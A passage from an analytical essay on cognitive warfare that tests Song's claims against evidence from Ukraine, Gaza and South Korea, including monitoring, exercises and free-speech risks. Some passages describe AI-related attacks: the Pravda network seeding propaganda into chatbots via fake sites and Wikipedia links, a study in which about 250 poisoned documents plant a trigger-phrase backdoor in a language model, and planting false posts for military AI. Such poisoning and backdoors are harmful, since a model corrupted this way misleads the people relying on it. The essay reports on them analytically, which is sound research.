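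The figures also don't support her conclusion that bots lead cognitive warfare on social media. They imply that three in four pro-Hamas accounts were not bots. The figure of 530 million viewers is almost certainly a count of potential views, which can include the same person many times. The Economist counted pro-Palestinian posts, a much larger category than posts supporting Hamas, and many people who posted about Gaza detested Hamas.

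Song infers from the volume of fake accounts that Hamas had planned its online campaign carefully before the war. This may be true, but the volume alone is not enough to establish it, since Iran or other sympathisers could have joined in, as she mentions.

She also acknowledges that Israeli air strikes on refugee camps and the resulting civilian deaths contributed to the criticism of Israel. That explanation deserves more weight than she gives it. Her figures change most steeply in the last week of October, when the death toll reported by Gaza's health ministry rose from about 5,000 to more than 8,000 and Israel began its ground offensive. In Gallup's polls, American approval of Israel's military action fell from 50% in November 2023 to 36% in March 2024, long after the burst of posts that Cyabra measured.

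The war between Israel and Hamas is a problem for Song's account of Ukraine. Russia was shut out of the big Western platforms and did badly with Western audiences. Hamas was shut out too, since Meta bans it and X removed hundreds of accounts linked to it, yet Israel lost support. Hamas did have Telegram and many sympathisers who were free to post, as Song could reply, but that would mean control of the platforms mattered less than how many people wanted to pass the message on. In both wars, opinion seems to have followed what people saw happening on the ground.

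### Why counting posts doesn't measure persuasion

A post count measures how much someone published, but not whether the posts reached people who didn't already agree, held their attention and changed what they thought, as persuasion requires. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election and found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

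Generative AI makes posts easier to produce, so counting them is even less informative. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down covert operations that used its models, including a Russian one that posted comments about Ukraine on Telegram. It found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the operations' audience. The best-known fake video of the war was no more successful. In March 2022 hackers released a clip in which a fake Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender, and the real Zelensky dismissed it the same day.

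AI can be very persuasive in other settings, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

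These results suggest that persuasion depends on a sustained exchange about the subject itself, which a bot adding hundreds of posts to a feed does not provide. The covert condition, which more closely resembles an influence operation, had almost no effect. Neither experiment was about a war, and people under bombardment may be much harder to persuade or may refuse to talk to an enemy's chatbot. Still, a state that wanted to use AI for persuasion would probably do better with conversations than with the floods of posts that Song describes.

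Ukraine also uses AI defensively. In a chapter summarised in ESIL's *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine’s Information Security Landscape* (2025), Maya Sobchuk describes its use to detect and counter disinformation, monitor influence operations and support official communication.

### Attacks on AI that advises commanders

Song's first forecast is that attackers will try to corrupt the data from which military AI learns.

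Hung (2026), in *俄羅斯利用AI打認知戰 西方國家強化媒體識讀教育* ("Russia uses AI to fight a cognitive war; Western countries strengthen media literacy education"), relays findings on Russia's Pravda network from the Finnish company CheckFirst and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Russian organisations set up large numbers of false news sites in many languages and fill them with propaganda. AI systems pick up this propaganda when they collect text from the web to learn from or to answer questions. The method works best in "data voids", subjects that ordinary news outlets haven't covered. In 2025 researchers found 1,907 links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles across 44 languages, which gives the propaganda a second route into chatbots.

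Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found disinformation in only about 5% of answers in a study published that August. They thought most of it resulted from a shortage of better sources rather than successful manipulation of the models.

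This only partly matches Song's forecast, because the network targets public chatbots and she was writing about military systems. Some of the chatbots' answers also come from a live web search, where removing a bad site solves the problem, whereas corrupted training data can stay in a model until someone retrains it. There is no public evidence that anyone has corrupted an AI system used by a commander.

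However, her forecast is technically plausible. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number hardly changed with model size. Making a model give a commander subtly bad advice would be harder, and an attacker would first have to get documents into data that an army presumably guards.

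Bienvenue and colleagues warn that military systems drawing on social media treat posts as objective facts, when what people post depends on what they feel and believe. An enemy could exploit this by planting false posts for the system to read during a battle, which may be easier than tampering with its training data. Ukraine collects civilian reports of Russian troops through eVorog, a chatbot on Telegram, but requires people to identify themselves through a state app first, which suggests that it takes the danger of false reports seriously.

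### Attacks on the brain

Song's second, much bolder forecast is that it may become possible to analyse brain waves with AI and use the results to attack people's brains, changing their emotions and triggering particular actions. She bases this on scientists' ability to observe which parts of the brain are active during grief or anger. She argues that an attacker who could strike the brain directly would prefer that to using information.

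There is better evidence that technology can read brains than that it can control them. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed patients type or speak through a computer. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing. But each person had to spend many hours in a scanner to train the system, and could defeat it by thinking about something else. The method therefore requires cooperation, which an enemy commander is unlikely to give.

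Controlling a brain from a distance is even further off. Magnetic stimulation can change mood and is an approved treatment for depression, but the coil has to be placed against the patient's head, usually in repeated sessions over several weeks. No published work shows that anyone can trigger a chosen thought or action from afar. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The restrictions show that Washington suspected an interest in such weapons, but do not show that any existed.

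People usually cite Havana syndrome here. From 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers reported headaches, dizziness and trouble concentrating, and some suspected a directed-energy weapon. In January 2025 most US intelligence agencies still thought it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, though two had become more open to the possibility that such a weapon existed. Even if one was used, it would have injured people without steering what they thought. Such injuries would fit the part of Song's definition about destroying an enemy's ability to decide, but that part is broad enough to also cover a missile strike on a headquarters.

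Song also counts interference with soldiers' exoskeletons, night-vision equipment and wearable devices as future cognitive warfare. These attacks are quite feasible, but most are ordinary electronic or cyber warfare. Counting them as cognitive warfare makes her forecast more likely to come true but less informative. She is more cautious in her advice to South Korea, putting better monitoring of cyberspace ahead of preparing for neuroweapons.

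## What Song thinks South Korea should do

Song's advice to South Korea is one paragraph at the end of her 2024 essay. She wants the government to treat cognitive warfare and state-backed disinformation as threats to cyberspace security, and to start by monitoring cyberspace better. She also recommends exercises, a common system of government communication, help from companies and civil society, and joint work with allies. She doesn't say which agency should run any of this or what it would cost.

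Those omissions matter because Song sees critical gaps in South Korea's cybersecurity resources, organisational capacity and coordination between sectors. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, she described these gaps in her April 2025 lecture, though she also said the country ranked high for digital infrastructure.

### What each recommendation is for

Monitoring comes first because a government can't answer a campaign it hasn't noticed. A single hostile comment looks like ordinary opinion, so analysts can usually recognise a campaign only by comparing accounts and finding, for instance, that hundreds posted the same text within minutes. Song also asks for better situational awareness, which in practice means knowing enough about events to tell whether a rumour is true.

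In the exercises she proposes, ministries and private organisations would act out a national crisis using prepared scenarios. She expects disinformation about military, political, social and environmental matters, and thinks a manual of predicted stories would make the real response more effective. Rehearsing also settles who checks a claim and who may speak for the government, which is useful even if an attacker picks a story that nobody predicted.

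The cross-ministry communication system and shared information platform are meant to help the government sort information, decide quickly and respond as one. Without them, South Korean authorities gave the public conflicting messages on 31 May 2023, even though nobody had spread disinformation. After North Korea launched a satellite, Seoul's city government sent residents a phone alert telling them to prepare to evacuate. About 20 minutes later, the interior ministry announced that the alert was a mistake.

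Song wants companies to share the work of monitoring. They have data that ministries don't, such as where an account logs in from. She also wants civil society to receive relevant information quickly. Another of her aims, strengthening the public's "view of security" (*anbogwan*), is vaguer and more contentious.

Song recommends that South Korea share intelligence, build a joint strategic communication system and cooperate on brain science with allies and friendly states, especially those in the Indo-Pacific. The case for sharing intelligence is strong, because one country may hold evidence about a campaign that another is struggling to explain. Joint brain research is much harder to justify, since nobody has shown that an enemy can control a brain from a distance.

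### A false report during a border crisis

The following example is invented, but it has a precedent. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in November 2010, South Koreans received fake text messages saying that the military was calling up reservists.

Suppose that soldiers exchange fire at the border one evening. Within an hour, a message in the defence ministry's name orders reservists in Gangwon province to report for duty. A video of a burning guard post comes with it. Under Song's proposals, the response might go like this:

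1. Monitors find the message on public websites, but most people are getting it in private chats that the government can't see. It learns how far the message has spread from citizens who forward it to a hotline.
2. The defence ministry checks whether it has called anyone up. This takes minutes, because it knows its own orders. Checking the video against the real guard post may take hours.
3. Officials enter both results on the shared platform, with the call-up marked as false and the video as unverified. The interior ministry, the police and the provincial government now have the same facts.
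4. The defence ministry announces that it has called up no reservists, explains how a real order would arrive, and says that it is still checking the video. Broadcasters and web portals carry the announcement.
5. Investigators look for the sender. The announcement didn't blame North Korea, so it remains correct if the sender was a bored teenager in Busan.

Calling everything fake at the fourth step is a tempting mistake, because if the video proves genuine, people will also doubt the denial of the call-up.

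### Exercises and allies since 2024

Some of what Song recommended has since happened, though others recommended it too. South Korea published a summary of its National Cybersecurity Basic Plan in September 2024, the month her essay appeared. In *International Cyber Operations*, So Jeong Kim (2026) quotes the plan's promise to lay a foundation for responding to disinformation that divides public opinion.

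Earlier cooperation with the United States focused mostly on hacking. The two countries held their first joint cyber drill in January 2024, which trained staff to share information on hacking attempts, according to The Korea Times (2024). By late 2025, American forces were developing a wargame about information operations for use with South Korean counterparts. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described it as a way to start conversations about planning operations together.

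The closest match to Song's advice is a tabletop exercise that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US-led commands in the country held in Seoul on 9 July 2026. The US Forces Korea (USFK) press release *ROK-U.S. Alliance Conducts Inaugural Communication Strategy (I2E2) TTX* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive exercise of its kind. The participants discussed how to counter foreign disinformation, coordinate responses to cyber, space and electromagnetic threats, and align their public messages. They included the defence, foreign, culture and science ministries, the communications regulator, the National Intelligence Service (NIS) and the police.

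This covers much of what Song wanted from ministries and allies, but the release lists no companies or civil society groups. In a real crisis, Naver, the country's dominant news portal, would matter more than most ministries. The release also describes the exercise as a success but does not list what went wrong, which is usually the most useful result of a rehearsal.

That month, South Korea's Cyber Operations Command joined Cyber Flag, a five-day American-led exercise with 25 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Operations Command to Join U.S.-Led Multinational Exercise 'Cyber Flag'*.

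In August, however, President Trump scaled back joint military exercises, and Foreign Minister Cho Hyun said that Seoul had no advance notice (Parks, 2026, *South Korean officials ‘not notified’ of US scaling back joint exercises*). Allies can't coordinate messages about decisions that one of them hasn't shared. North Korea could have used the incident to tell South Koreans that Washington ignores them, and it would hardly have needed to invent anything.

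### North Korean troops and the embassy banner

The war became an issue in Korean politics soon after Song's essay, when the NIS announced in October 2024 that North Korea had begun sending troops to Russia. *Signals in the Noise* (Frassineti, 2025) cites South Korean military figures of roughly 11,000 soldiers by December and another 3,000 in early 2025. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the reports as a "canard", and Russia and North Korea did not confirm the deployment until the end of April 2025.

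Some European bodies that counter disinformation at first mislabelled the news of the troops as Russian disinformation. They were trying in good faith to do what Song recommends, and to do it quickly. Their error suggests that better intelligence sharing should come before faster replies. It also suggests that Song's emphasis on the Indo-Pacific is too narrow, because South Korea had information that Europeans needed.

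Frassineti argues for closer European-Korean cooperation on cyber and information issues, since North Korea's 2024 treaty with Russia also covers them. Hackers linked to North Korea have used Russian ransomware and tried to steal information from Ukrainian government agencies. This is evidence that the two countries cooperate in hacking, but it is much less clear whether Russia is teaching North Korea to influence South Korean opinion.

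In February 2026 the Russian embassy in Seoul hung a 15-metre banner reading "Victory Will Be Ours", a Soviet slogan from the Second World War. South Korea's foreign ministry asked the embassy to remove it, but the embassy refused. The Korea Times editorial *Russia's cognitive war on Korean soil* called this cognitive warfare and foreign interference in South Korean politics. It suggested that Russia wanted to win Koreans over and may also have wanted to cause pain and revulsion.

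If both aims count, almost any provocative display would qualify. Song's definition is stricter because it requires an attempt to change decisions, and it is hard to name a South Korean decision that the banner was likely to change. Her recommendations would have added little anyway, since everyone could see the banner and knew who had put it up, which made it a problem for diplomats.

### Can anyone prove that an account is foreign?

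Anonymous comments are a harder problem. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026), a study led by KAIST, a South Korean science university, looked for foreign influence in comments on Naver, the main news source for 63% of South Korean adults. The researchers started with 70 accounts that the Institute for National Security Strategy had identified in 2024 as foreign actors. These accounts had posted 356,378 comments, an average of about 5,000 each. They then collected comments by connected users and by everyone who had commented on the same articles, which gave them 112 million comments posted by about 4 million users between 2006 and 2025.

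Their AI model labels a comment as suspected trolling if the writer appears to be in a particular foreign state and the comment expresses moral condemnation of South Korea or that state's rivals, or moral praise for that state or its partners. The model judges the writer's location by a marker derived from the internet address and by non-native language. The study doesn't name the state, but it describes Russia as a partner and the United States and Japan as rivals, which fits China best.

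The model combined these labels with other information about each user and flagged 23,998 accounts, about 0.6% of the total. Their comments condemned more often than they praised, and condemning comments were more likely to reach the top of a thread. Kim Young-jun (2026), in *2만여 개 네이버 계정, 韓 정치 갈등 조장* ("Over 20,000 Naver accounts stirred up South Korean political conflict"), reports that seven of the ten most frequent targets were well-known South Korean politicians from both left and right.

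The researchers call these accounts "suspected" because a model classified them and nobody has checked each one. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which comments looked foreign, but mainly because of the obvious location marker. That marker can't show whether a government is paying someone. A Chinese student angry about something in the Korean news could meet all three conditions. A professional might avoid meeting the first by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. North Korean operators would be even harder to identify by their language, since Korean is their mother tongue.

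Similar manipulation can also come from within a country. In the "Druking" scandal of 2018, South Korean bloggers used software to inflate the votes on Naver comments, and a court later convicted a provincial governor of conspiring with them.

Song has no direct answer to this difficulty. Her essay describes disinformation as state-backed, which assumes that someone has already traced it. But most of her practical advice works without attribution, as the border example shows. Changes to platform design can also work without it. Naver ranks comments by likes as a share of all votes, so it could discount votes from accounts with abnormal activity, whoever runs them. This would be fairer than acting on suspected nationality, and would also catch domestic manipulation like Druking's.

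### Who should do the monitoring?

Song writes that peacetime cognitive warfare is regarded as a joint matter for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. This is the most difficult part of her position in South Korea, where NIS officers secretly posted comments favouring the conservative candidate before the 2012 presidential election. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for the agency's former director. The military's Cyber Command also posted political comments. Song advises its successor, the Cyber Operations Command, so she presumably knows this history well, but her recommendations include no safeguard against a repeat.

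South Korean governments have been trying to pass a general cybersecurity law since 2006. So Jeong Kim, who works at the Institute for National Security Strategy, attributes their failure to public distrust of the NIS and fear of domestic surveillance. Without such a law, the public, private and military sectors still manage cybersecurity under separate laws. The coordination gap that Song described in her lecture is therefore partly a problem of trust, because many people are especially reluctant to give more power to the NIS, the agency best placed to close it.

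Even the research has this problem, because the institute that supplied KAIST's 70 starting accounts belongs to the NIS. The institute may well have identified the accounts correctly, but independent researchers should check them before any government acts on the results.

Defence against psychological warfare can easily become an effort to influence a country's own citizens, as an episode in South Korea in April 2023 shows. President Yoon Suk-yeol had ordered countermeasures against North Korean "psychological warfare". Asia Business Daily's *North Korea or the Public... Conflicting Interpretations of 'North Korean Psychological Warfare'* reports that a Unification Ministry official then confirmed that the ministry's own psychological warfare would target South Korean citizens, so that they would hold "a proper view toward North Korea". Je Seong-ho, a law professor and former human rights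 ambassador, objected that such operations are for use against enemies. Song's wish to strengthen the public's view of security is open to the same objection, unless it means only teaching people to recognise manipulation.

Governments and their supporters can also spread false claims about foreign interference. When Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Election Commission. The following month a news site, Sky Daily, reported that American and South Korean forces had caught 99 Chinese spies at one of the commission's buildings. US Forces Korea said the story was entirely false. A monitoring centre run from the president's office might have been under pressure to confirm it. A civilian body that publishes its criteria and answers to parliament would be safer, even if it were slower.

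### Free speech

Song's proposals threaten free speech less than this history might suggest, because she doesn't ask for new crimes or powers to delete posts. Other South Koreans have gone much further. *Problem of combating fake news in a globalized world* (Min, 2026) describes heavy fines and prison terms for political deepfakes during elections, punitive damages for deliberately spreading false information, and defamation laws that can punish even true statements. Critics fear that such laws discourage journalism and satire and let politicians decide what counts as fake.

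The Constitutional Court has accepted part of this argument before. In December 2010 it struck down a law against false communications intended to harm the public interest, because the law was too vague. Prosecutors had been using it against people accused of spreading the fake call-up messages after the Yeonpyeong shelling.

Min adds that the current laws are strongest against people in South Korea, whom the police can find, and weakest against foreign creators and platforms. If North Korea ran thousands of anonymous accounts through servers in several countries, the authorities might identify the source and still have nobody to prosecute. This supports Song's approach, because a prepared public reply works even when the culprit cannot be prosecuted.

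Song writes that state-backed disinformation is in effect regarded as cyberterrorism or a cyberattack. This makes sense for a network of bots, but applying her approach to comment sections could justify surveillance of ordinary people's arguments.

### Yang Uk's alternative

Yang Uk, a military strategist, proposes a more aggressive programme than Song, whose advice is almost entirely defensive. Yang's 2025 report for the Asan Institute in Seoul, *결심체계를 뒤흔드는 인지전* ("Cognitive warfare that shakes the decision-making system"), calls for specialists and new equipment in the short term, a wider concept of operations for government, civilians and the military in the medium term, and "cognitive superiority" in the long term. His methods include narrative experts and content farms that could use AI to produce material in bulk.

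Yang, though, is more cautious than Song about the army's role in peacetime. He argues that managing political messages towards a potential enemy cannot be the army's job, and government and civilians must do it together. He notes that other countries put their intelligence agencies at the centre of this work, but doing so in South Korea would bring back the problem of the NIS.

Yang is also more specific about North Korea. He thinks its most dangerous narrative is the one it uses to justify its nuclear weapons and their first use, so that Washington will accept it as a nuclear power. He thinks this could work on an "America First" president. If he is right, the most important audience is in the White House, and monitoring Naver would not protect it.

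His evidence about the South Korean public is less convincing. As an example of the danger of cognitive warfare, he cites the favourable treatment of Kim Jong Un during the 2018 inter-Korean talks, when some South Koreans called him cute. But they may just have liked what they saw on television, or hoped for peace. Free-speech critics fear this habit of treating an unwelcome opinion as the product of an enemy attack.

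### How far Ukraine's experience applies

Ukraine won over Western audiences after an open invasion by an enemy that almost every Ukrainian could identify. South Korea faces ambiguous pressure in peacetime, and its people disagree about how to deal with North Korea. The kind of government message that unites Ukrainians may therefore look partisan in South Korea.

South Korea would also find it harder than Ukraine to reach the enemy's population. Yang points out that the internet is unsuitable for influencing North Koreans because so few can use it. Ukraine could send messages to Russian families, and in November 2024 its military intelligence stepped up a campaign urging North Korean soldiers to defect. South Korea has relied on leaflets, radio and loudspeakers at the border, and it switched off the loudspeakers in June 2025 to reduce tension.

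Song's proposal for cooperation with companies is more practical in South Korea than it was in Ukraine, because Naver and KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, belong to companies subject to South Korean law. Ukraine had to rely on Telegram. Google, Meta and X would still be hard to compel.

The most important difference is that South Korea could have much less time to prepare. Western governments warned of Russia's invasion for months, but Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and a border clash could escalate within hours. Officials would then have no time to work out who should speak and what they could safely say. The exercises are therefore probably the most urgent of Song's recommendations, and they are also among the cheapest.
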